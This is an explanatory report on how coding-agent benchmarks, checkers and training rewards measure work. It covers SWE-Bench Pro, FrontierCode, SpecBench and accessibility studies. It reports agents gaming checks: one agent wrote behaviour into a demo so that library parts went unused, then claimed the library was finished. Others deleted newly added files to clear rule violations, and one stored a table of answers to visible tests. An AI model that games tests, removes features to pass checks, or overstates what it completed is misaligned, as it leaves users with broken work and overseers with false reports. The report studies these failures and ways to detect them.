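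OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit of its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in the project's own code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

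Besides overly strict tests, vague prompts and misleading prompts, OpenAI found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' route. Both figures may be low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more useful for finding tests that reject sound work than tests that accept bad work.

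The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score must come from them. Weak tests could explain many of those passes, and memorization could explain others, since a model that has seen the original solution can supply a function name the task never gave. Ganhotra points out that in its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorization. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

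METR's one case in 27 and OpenAI's 30% differ partly because they count different things. OpenAI counted tasks that are broken in any way. METR counted valid solutions among failed attempts, and most failed attempts by an older agent are wrong. Suppose the tests for 5% of tasks reject every correct solution, all other tests are perfect, and an agent's correct solutions are spread evenly across both groups. An agent that solves half the tasks correctly fails the tests on 52.5% of them, and about one in 21 of those failures is a false reject. An agent that solves 95% correctly fails on 9.75%, and almost half of those failures are false rejects. With the same tests, a failure becomes much weaker evidence of a wrong solution as agents improve.

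Maintainers write tests to confirm one change, and usually have no reason to allow for every other way of making it. In an ordinary project this does little harm, because a person can look at a failing test and fix the test. An automatic gate would instead send the agent back to change correct code.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark meant to predict whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of its method. More than 20 open-source developers turned work from their own projects into tasks with grading criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that passes all the blockers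 is scored by the weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including minor points of style and readability.

Programs do all the grading:

| What is graded | How | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Tests run on the agent's code | Fixed tests |
| The same, where many solutions are possible | A language model first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match | Tests, after a model's edits |
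| Build, style and existing functions | The project's own commands | Whether the command succeeds |
| The agent's own tests | They run on the old, faulty code and must fail there | Fixed rule |
| Scope | Limits on which files may change and by how much | Fixed rule, sometimes a model |
| Code quality | A language model reads the change against written instructions | A model's score |

The human judgment therefore comes before any agent attempts the task. To test the criteria, each author tried to earn a pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores ranked them sensibly. Lu and colleagues report a rate of false accepts 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, based on their analysis of agents' attempts. That is encouraging, but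 they were measuring their own product, and they give no comparison with blind verdicts from maintainers like those METR collected. They also kept the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which makes outside checks difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on an intermediate version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

When FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Passing solutions lose points for minor faults, so the share of its changes that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

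Scores also depend on how much the tasks require. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7% between the two versions. The new tasks are larger and have 43% more blockers. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each blocker, it would meet all of them 48% of the time on a task with seven and 35% of the time on a task with ten. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the same bug exists in two places and the prompt mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

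Applying such standards to human work gives a result like METR's 68%, so past approval by a human reviewer is evidently an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the merged change had missed. In one task, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

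Agents can pass FrontierCode tasks by obtaining the solution instead of working it out. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* runs 132 FrontierCode tasks three times per agent. It uses Cognition's scanner and a language model to check for prohibited access to solutions, and gives zero to any passing attempt where they find it. METR's researchers had the same problem in 2025, when they had to exclude several runs in which agents had found the human solution online.

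### What a refusal measures

One of Cognition's examples shows how hard it can be to separate quality from taste. The task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line of each long warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer had made it a requirement for merging that the whole message go through the function. Otherwise, if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. Another maintainer might have merged the change and left that problem for later.

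No test of the program's present behaviour could have caught this, because that behaviour was correct. A reviewer who objects to such code is predicting how it will affect future edits. Reviewers will disagree about such predictions more than about whether a bug is gone, which is probably one source of the noise in METR's verdicts. METR's main results can't show how often two maintainers of one project agree on the same change, because METR divided scikit-learn's changes between the project's two reviewers.

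Little in METR's results suggests gaming. The agents could not see the tests that graded them, and much of the poor code quality more likely arose because nobody had told them what the project expected or let them revise their single attempt after comments, as human contributors usually can. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Its smaller study supports this reading, since it is easy to remind an agent to add documentation or run the linter. Rejections for bugs are harder to explain by missing instructions, because the issue told the agent what to fix.

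Cognition, by contrast, keeps FrontierCode's prompts deliberately short and expects the agent to infer many requirements from the surrounding code, as an experienced contributor would. By that standard, missing a convention is the agent's fault. Somebody running an acceptance gate can partly avoid the dispute by writing the conventions down, as FrontierCode's first version did for testing, linting and style. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored only 13.4% on that version's 50 hardest tasks, so written guidelines did not remove the gap for mid-2026 models.

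The agents in METR's larger study are now more than a year old, so its 24-point gap isn't a reliable estimate for current agents. Repeating the maintainer reviews with newer agents' work could give an up-to-date figure. METR also suggests letting agents respond to review comments and measuring how long they and human developers take to produce a change that the project will merge. A study of first attempts can't distinguish an agent that needs one round of comments from one that never produces a mergeable change.

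## Experiments that give agents access to the checker

An agent in everyday use can often run the checks and revise its work until everything passes, unlike the agents in METR's maintainer reviews. In four experiments from 2026, researchers gave agents a checker's results or told them how to check their own work, then judged the deliverables by a separate measure.

### A passing demo and an unused library

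In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to reproduce the behaviour of Microsoft's React data table in Angular. React and Angular are both frameworks for building web pages. The task called for a reusable library, a set of parts that programmers can install and use in their own applications. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran GitHub's Copilot agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

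They scored the results with 222 tests. Each test operates a table in a browser, for instance by clicking a column heading, and compares one aspect of the table's behaviour with the original's. The library displays nothing by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small application that shows tables built from the library's parts.

In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests as often as they liked and saw each test's name and result, but not its code. For six of those twelve, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". For the other six, the researchers removed this warning along with some other guidance.

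| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs with an unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
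| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Judged by the tests alone, access helped a lot. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agent's library scored 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never used the tests, and its library scored 161, about the same as the libraries from agents without access.

The researchers also inspected the code for four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one of these parts was unused or missing. Of the 48 parts across all 12 runs, 12 existed in the library but the demo never used them, and another eight were missing. For these unused and missing parts, the agent had written the behaviour directly into the demo, and the tests could check only the demo. One deliverable was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library at all, although the agent's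 final message listed reusable table parts, sorting, selection and resizing as finished.

Reading code can miss an indirect connection, so Ma and colleagues confirmed the result with an ablation. They replaced the working code in each of the 12 unused parts with code that does nothing, then reran the relevant tests. If the demo relied on the library, some tests would fail. In one GPT-5.5 deliverable, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. The same edit to a Claude deliverable whose demo did use its library reduced the passes from 29 to 17. Disabling the 12 unused parts changed no test results, while disabling each of the three control parts reduced the passes by between 7 and 15.

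The ablation shows that the test score gave no information about those 12 parts. Some of the unused code may work well, but someone who installs the library gets code that the 222 passes don't cover.

The comparison with the runs without access is less clean than it looks in the table. Agents without access delivered no demo for the tests to run on, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's parts. This ruled out unused parts in that group, but not missing ones. One of the Claude libraries lacked code for arrow-key navigation, although the study counts that part as sound. The researchers' demos could also affect the scores. An early version of one demo supplied some navigation itself, and removing that code lowered the library's score from 170 to 148.

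Access to the checker also improved some of the work. In four of the six Claude runs with access, the demo used all four library parts and all 222 tests passed, while the best library from an agent without access passed 189. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with access and 17 to 27 without, so the feedback seems to have kept the agent working on real gaps. But even these four deliverables lacked the packaging file and unit tests that Claude wrote in every run without access.

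Three runs per cell are too few to show whether the warning helped Claude or how often other agents would behave this way. The study covers only one component and two models, and Ma and colleagues leave that frequency open. Still, the finding suggests a simple precaution. A client who wants a library can supply the demo, as the researchers did for the other group, so that the tests can pass only if the library itself does the work.

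A related problem can arise when agents write the tests themselves. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, agents rebuilt the text viewer `less`, and their version accepted and stored eleven command-line options that the rest of the program never used. These options remained after four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A test can confirm that a program accepts an option without checking that the option does anything.

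### Repairing a violation or removing the feature

A checker can also tell an agent which rule it has broken and where. *Fixed or Deleted?* measured how well agents repair their code when they receive such reports. Its author is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops and sells the checker in the study. The same team planted the violations and wrote the scoring program. The outcome of every run is public, but anyone who wants to rescore the code must sign a confidentiality agreement.

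The team prepared 25 small code changes to ten open-source projects, each adding a plausible feature, and planted 31 rule violations in them. Some violations broke a project's conventions, such as a ban on console output in service code. Others broke rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and others were missing tests that the project requires. Three models of different sizes (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) attempted each change five times under each condition, for 125 runs per model and condition.

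Agents without the checker had to review the change and fix any problems it introduced. Agents with the checker received a list of findings, each with a location and a goal for the repair but no code, and could make another pass if findings remained. No agent could compile the code or run tests.

The scoring program checked whether the planted violation was gone and whether every file the change had added still existed and contained code. The team later compiled nearly all the apparent repairs and read them to check whether the agent had removed features within a file. In the table, a genuine repair is one that also passed this inspection.

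| Model and condition (125 runs each) | Violation gone | Of these, new file removed | Of these, genuine repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 48 | 13 | 32 |
| Haiku 4.5 with findings, deletion check off | 108 | 19 | 67 |
| Haiku 4.5 with findings and deletion check | 114 | 7 | 86 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 90 | 31 | 57 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with findings, deletion check off | 121 | 29 | 87 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with findings and deletion check | 120 | 2 | 113 |
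| Fable 5.1 alone | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| Fable 5.1 with findings, deletion check off | 125 | 17 | 106 |
| Fable 5.1 with findings and deletion check | 125 | 0 | 116 |

Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed a newly added file in 44 of 125 runs when working alone. The count includes a few related actions, such as emptying a file. Deleting a new file that breaks a rule removes the violation, but it also removes the feature the change was meant to add. If runs were scored only on whether the violation was gone, Fable would score 80% and Sonnet 72%, although they made almost the same number of genuine repairs.

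Giving agents located findings without the deletion check raised the share of genuine repairs by 28 percentage points for Haiku, 24 for Sonnet and 40 for Fable. Adding the deletion check, which reports when an agent has removed a file that the change added, raised the share by another 15 points for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable, though Fable's increase could be due to chance. Sonnet deleted such files in 31 runs without the checker, 29 with the other findings and two with the deletion check added. Sonnet with the full checker made twice as many genuine repairs as Fable without it, at about a fifth of the cost.

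The deletion check only detects the removal of whole files, so an agent can still remove a feature within a file. In 21 of the Python repairs across all conditions, the agent kept the file but deleted the validation code that the change had been meant to add. The repair then satisfied the rule about which parts of the code may use which others, because the code that broke the rule was gone.

In one case, Haiku, a small model, did worse with the checker than without it. A code change had added a required parameter to a function without updating four existing calls, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed only the reported call, and the checker then found nothing more. Without the checker, Haiku fixed the fault completely in all five runs. The larger models gave the parameter a default value, which repaired all four calls. The company has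 since changed the checker to report all four.

The team also prepared five changes with no violations. Agents without the checker made unnecessary code edits in 61 of 75 runs and removed the feature in another five. Agents with the checker, which reported no violations, left the code alone every time. However, the agents without the checker had been told to look for problems in the change, while those with it had been told to fix the findings on a list, which was empty.

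The same difference affects the main comparison, as does the chance of another pass. Comparing the checker with and without its deletion check is better controlled, because everything else stayed the same. Comments from GitHub Copilot's code review made little difference. Haiku made genuine repairs in 32% of runs when it received these comments instead of the checker's findings, compared with 26% when it worked alone. Sonnet's rate was 46% in both cases. Copilot had no special instructions about the projects' rules.

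Nine free analysis tools, run without project-specific rules, found eight of the 31 violations. Rust's compiler and linter found six, partly because some projects had written their rules into the build settings. CodeAssure found at least part of all 31, but the team had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule the team then deliberately broke. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to configure a checker with a project's rules, but is weak evidence of which tool is better. Several of the free tools also accept custom rules.

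The high repair rates also depend on the checker having a rule for every violation. In ordinary projects, many rules appear only in a contributor guide or aren't written down at all. An agent has to find violations of those rules itself, and the four broken calls show that a short list of findings from the checker can discourage it from looking.

### Visible scores, hidden scores and inability

An agent building a larger program can fail in many ways besides breaking a known rule. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set combined the features, as a user of the finished program would. For a database,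 the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query.

The study's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on how it searched for better versions. The gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the largest tenth of gaps exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. On that trend, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser.

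Size predicts the gap only weakly, though, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). A large program made of independent parts can be easier to get right than a small one whose features interact.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because the specification already requires the features to work together. But an agent that tries its best and falls short would also have a gap. Suppose every feature works alone, and each pair of features has an independent 10% chance of not working together. The program passes all the visible tests. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The gap is 47 points, about the same as Claude Code's, without any gaming. The gap would tend to be wider in larger programs with more interacting features.

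Some of the gaps came from gaming. In one run, an agent asked for a C compiler delivered a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score. However, the researchers inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, agents had built features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table.

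Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents had been capable of passing such tests and lacked only the feedback from them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 for one database, but grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other programs. The researchers conclude that some combinations were too hard for the agents, and so concede much of the objection about inability.

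A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision in a separate project provides more evidence. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Its developer used another test collection and never optimised it for SpecBench, so the 14.5-point gap can't have come from working towards the visible tests. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Such programs make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests for this task. The collection used in development contained only valid programs, so the compiler probably lacks this behaviour because those tests didn't cover it.

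A raw gap therefore needs a comparison. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, compares the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design on the same two sets of cases. On a concrete-building design task, the agents' gap was 0.107 reward points larger (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. SpecBench's reference programs pass every test, so the hidden tests are possible to pass, but they may still be harder than the visible ones.

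A better control would be the same agents working from the specification alone. Every agent in SpecBench had access to the visible tests, so the study can't show whether access helped or harmed their scores on the hidden tests. It does show that a nearly perfect visible score is a poor predictor of how well a large program will work. That matters to anyone deciding whether to accept the program, but improving the agent also requires knowing what caused the gap between the scores, because a stricter rule against gaming wouldn't help an agent that lacked the ability to write a working program.

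The evidence on whether stronger models have smaller gaps is mixed. In SpecBench, models with better scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, which is consistent with inability causing much of the problem. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found larger gaps among newer models when it compared standard benchmark scores with scores under stricter conditions. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, though the gap did not grow in the same way among GPT models. Cursor concedes that its own model's standard score on one benchmark reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A stronger model could well be better both at making features work together, which SpecBench mostly measures, and at finding existing answers, which Cursor's comparison mainly concerns.

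Giving agents more attempts doesn't reliably close the gap either. In an earlier version of the study, included in the SpecBench paper, agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, and each program's speed in isolation was compared with its effect on a full training job. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that really improved by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. In SpecBench itself, longer searches gave less consistent results, but the gap never disappeared.

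Asking agents to watch for gaming has had mixed results. In the earlier study, agents in one condition reviewed their own progress for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. The rate of improvements that were not real fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also found that requiring written reflection did not consistently reduce reward hacking, though it had only two runs for each combination of task type and model size.

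A program can be wrong even when the gap is zero. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, reports wrong solutions that passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests may miss the same faults as the visible ones, especially if the same people wrote both.

### Accessibility scores and websites that still work

Websites can fail in ways that their accessibility checkers don't test for. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites from ordinary requests that did not mention accessibility. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. Three automated checkers, including axe-core, tested the pages when they first loaded and as a script worked through each site's main functions.

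The researchers combined the reports into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (1 − (*v* + *b*)/2)

Here *v* is the share of page elements with a violation, and *b* is the share of WCAG criteria violated, out of those the checkers cover. The 90 sites averaged 88.3. All of them had text with too little contrast, and the average site had about 80 elements with violations. Yet 80 of the 90 passed every functional test, which checked actions such as creating a recipe. None of the agents had run an accessibility check while building the sites.

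The researchers then rebuilt 24 of the sites twice, with the same agents and models, adding a different set of instructions each time. One set told the agent to audit the finished site for many kinds of accessibility problems. The other dealt with contrast and included scripts for measuring it.

| Average over 24 matched sites | No instructions | General instructions | Contrast instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
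| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Share of elements with a contrast violation | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |

The general instructions raised the accessibility score by about 4 points, recovering about a third of the 12 points the average site had originally lost. But functional correctness fell by 19 points. The meal planner had the largest drop, from 93.1 to 62.5. The travel site dropped by 12.5 points, which is what one completely broken site out of eight would produce, so a few badly broken sites may account for much of the average drop.

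Repeated runs of the same agent and model also differ. Without instructions, the highest and lowest of three runs were on average 6.6 points apart for accessibility and 7.4 for functional correctness. Averaging over 24 pairs reduces this noise, and both changes under the general instructions were statistically significant. The 3-point drop under the contrast instructions was small and inconsistent between projects.

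The contrast instructions raised the accessibility score slightly more than the general ones and broke far less, so agents can improve accessibility without breaking much functionality. The contrast instructions covered a narrower problem, and their scripts made the results easy to measure. Agents ran some accessibility check in 19 of the 24 runs with the contrast instructions, compared with 11 of the 24 with the general ones. Much of the general instructions' effect may therefore have come from their advice rather than from a checker's feedback. When agents did run checks under the general instructions, they often used Axe, which also contributed to the researchers' score, so the score is a less independent measure of improvement.

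The researchers also asked three blind people to carry out tasks on six of the sites, one pair of each kind. The same agent and model had built both sites in a pair, one without instructions and one with the general instructions. The tool counts below are for the sites built without instructions.

| Website | Elements flagged by tools | Criteria violated | Problems each tester reported, no instructions | Problems each tester reported, general instructions |
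|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The tools flagged the most elements on the travel journal, where the testers reported the fewest problems. The tools flagged fewer elements on the meal planner, but the testers reported about three times as many problems there. Some of this mismatch is expected. Poor contrast, the tools' most frequent finding across the study, affects people with low vision but not someone who relies entirely on a screen reader. A blind user also has more chances to get stuck on a long form with many controls than on a page that is mostly for reading.

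With the general instructions, the testers' total reports fell from 38 to 32. Reports fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. This suggests a modest real improvement, but three testers and three pairs of sites are too few for a reliable estimate. The sites came from the quarter with the best automated scores, so they may have had less room to improve. Each tester also did the same tasks on both sites in a pair, so practice may have made the second site easier.

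Some of the accessibility repairs created new barriers. Agents often gave controls longer descriptions for screen readers but left out the words visible on the screen. Someone who operates a computer by voice usually says the visible words, so the computer may not find the control. The new description could help a blind user while hindering a sighted user who can't use a mouse. Automated checkers can detect this fault, so rerunning the full audit after each repair would catch many such cases.

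### Three outcomes of feedback

When a checker reports no faults, the agent may have made a real repair, which fixes the fault and leaves the rest of the deliverable intact. It may instead have produced a superficial pass, for example by deleting the feature that broke the rule, or fixed the reported fault but caused damage elsewhere. In the pass-value formula, a real repair raises the share of good drafts, a superficial pass raises the chance that a bad draft passes, and damage lowers the share of good drafts.

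In *Fixed or Deleted?*, all 125 runs with Fable 5.1 removed the planted violation when the deletion check was off. Of these, 106 were real repairs, 17 were superficial passes that removed a new file, and two failed the later inspection. With the deletion check on, no files were lost, but only ten more runs ended in real repairs. Inspection failures rose from two to nine because rewritten code in one project did not compile. The deletion check therefore replaced some superficial passes with damaged code. Compiling the code during the runs would have revealed those errors, and the agents might then have corrected them.

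An average score can hide damage even when the checks detect it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a revision that raised the average score on the visible tasks from 72.8 to 76.5 but lowered the score for summarising meetings from 97 to 0 and the score for a spreadsheet task from 99 to 5. The selection procedure still preferred the revised version because its average was higher. A gate that compared each task's score with its previous score would have stopped the revision.

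Damage is often easier to catch than a superficial pass, because a project can rerun everything that worked before. The functional tests in Huq and colleagues' study would have exposed many of the broken websites if the agents had been able to run them. Rerunning a check may not reveal a superficial pass, because the agent's work already satisfies that check. Detecting one takes other evidence, such as a hidden test, a person trying to use the deliverable, or an ablation like the one in *Building to the Test*. The ablation is unusual because it needs no separate list of correct answers. If someone disables a part that the client asked for and every test still passes, the tests were not checking that part.

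## Training experiments that use validators as rewards

In the experiments above, a checker's report affected only one deliverable. Training on the checker's verdicts changes the model, so the rewarded habits carry over to later tasks.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, trained a small coding model to write accessible web pages, with reports from the checker axe-core as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that repeats these steps for each request:

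1. The model writes several different pages in response to the same request, six in this case.
2. A browser opens each page, and axe-core counts the elements that break a rule.
3. A formula turns each report into a number. Every affected element costs between 0.1 (minor) and 0.4 (critical), and the reward is 2 minus the total cost, with a minimum of zero.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each page's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the page's advantage.
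5. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that pages with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and adds a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

If three of the six pages have one serious violation each and the other three have four each, with a penalty of 0.3 per violation, the rewards are 1.7 and 0.8. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

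In this kind of training, the model gets one number for the whole page and never sees the validator's report, whereas an agent that receives feedback reads which link lacks a name and repairs it. Training then favours everything about the higher-scoring pages, including features unrelated to accessibility. If the pages with one violation happened to be shorter, training would also favour short pages. If all six pages earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

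### Accessibility violations as the reward

Yoon and colleagues tested the trained model, A11yn, on 300 requests that it had not seen in training, and the improvement carried over. Their main measure, the weighted number of violations per page element, fell from 0.38 to 0.15. A11yn achieved this in one attempt, while the untrained model reached 0.21 after revising each page over three rounds using violation reports.

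The test used the same checker as the reward and the same relative weights for the four severity levels. A lower score therefore shows that training reduced the violations the reward penalized. A11yn could have lowered its score by writing smaller pages, since the reward counts violations without dividing by page size. The published figures imply that its pages had about 10% fewer elements than the original model's, but weighted violations fell by 64%, so smaller pages explain little of the improvement.

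About half of the drop in affected elements came from one rule, which requires all content to lie inside labelled regions such as "main" or "navigation". Well-chosen regions let screen reader users jump between parts of a page. A page with everything in one "main" region also satisfies the rule but gives them nothing to jump between. Violations of the contrast rule fell from 702 to 418, a change that people with low vision would probably notice.

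The only other measure besides the checker was an appearance score from the language model GPT-4.1, based on how well the pages rendered, their relevance, their layout and how modern they looked. The score stayed at 3.6 out of 5, some evidence that the trained model had not started to produce nearly empty pages. The study included no disabled users, no screen reader or keyboard tests, and no second checker. The reward was also no higher for a useful image description than for the word "image".

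A language-model judge could cover some of this gap. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) planted semantic accessibility faults, the kind that automated tools miss, and language-model judges caught 80% to 92% of them. The researchers suggest using these judges as rewards. Training would differ from the test, however, because it would favour whichever faults the judge tends to overlook.

### When training on a static checker improved correctness

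Rewarding a validator's verdict can also improve qualities that the validator doesn't measure. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four coding models with one reward at a time and then tested whether their programs worked. One reward required only that the code parse, another was based on analysing the code without running it, and the third was based on running tests. The table averages the pass rates on the study's five sets of test problems.

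| Model | Before training | Syntax reward | Static-checking reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9% | 45.0% | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 59.4% |

Using static checking as the reward raised the average score for three of the four models, and for those three it did slightly better than using tests as the reward. It also cut training time by up to half for some models. The score gains were small. On one problem set, Seed-Coder solved only one more problem out of 164. Two pairs of the problem sets also share problems, so the five results are not independent.

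The fourth step of GRPO likely explains this. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls running the code the most faithful reward for code generation but notes that its feedback is often sparse. Ouyang and colleagues trained on hard problems, where every attempt in a group may fail its tests and receive the same reward of zero. A static checker can still distinguish a nearly sound program from a hopeless one. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, describes a reward for each step of an agent's work, based on how the compiler's error messages change. An edit that reduces six type errors to four would receive a reward immediately, before any test passes.

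The syntax reward was too easy to satisfy. DiffuCoder, which refines a whole program at once instead of writing it from left to right, scored worse on all five sets after training with this reward, by nine points on average. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, although the scores alone can't establish that.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. Some models trained with a single automated quality score as the reward learned to write trivial code.

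Kadam also reran many of the techniques to compare them with best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative in which an untrained model writes several programs and a ranking formula, partly based on an analyser, picks one. With the same number of model calls, the training techniques clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues their own analysers reported. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques of all kinds on one model, only one clearly beat best-of-n on the quality it targeted, about as many as would be expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues compared their trained models with single attempts by the untrained ones, which is an easier standard. Their result shows that a model can learn something about correctness from a static checker, but not that training is the best use of the checker.

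### Sums, gates and multipliers

Most deliverables need more than one check, so somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) publishes its whole formula. In this system, one agent looks up records, such as available flights, and a second writes a small web form where the user chooses among them. The first agent then makes the booking. The reward trains only the agent that writes the forms, and the first matching line in this table sets its value:

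| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code can be extracted | 0 |
| Wrong format | 0.02 |
| Incomplete code | 0.05 |
| Code uses icons that do not exist | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Page fails to render | 0.10 |
| Page renders but is nearly empty | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.20 + 0.80 × *Q* × *A* |

*Q* is a language model's rating of the form, from 0 to 1, and mostly reflects whether the form has the necessary functions and controls. *A*, the accessibility multiplier, depends on three faults: labels that are not plain text, labels that are too long, and drop-down lists that are not linked to their labels. *A* is 1 if the form has none of these faults and 0.5 if every eligible label and control has them. A form rated 0.8 without label faults receives a reward of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.84, while a form rated 1 with all the faults receives only 0.60. If a third of the labels on the form rated 0.8 were not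 plain text, *A* would be about 0.92 and the reward about 0.79.

An earlier version of the reward gave every failure zero. When all the forms in a group failed, the model learned nothing from them, even if one had come much closer to passing than the others. The small steps from 0 to 0.15 fix this, and they stay below 0.20 so that no failed form can outscore a working one.

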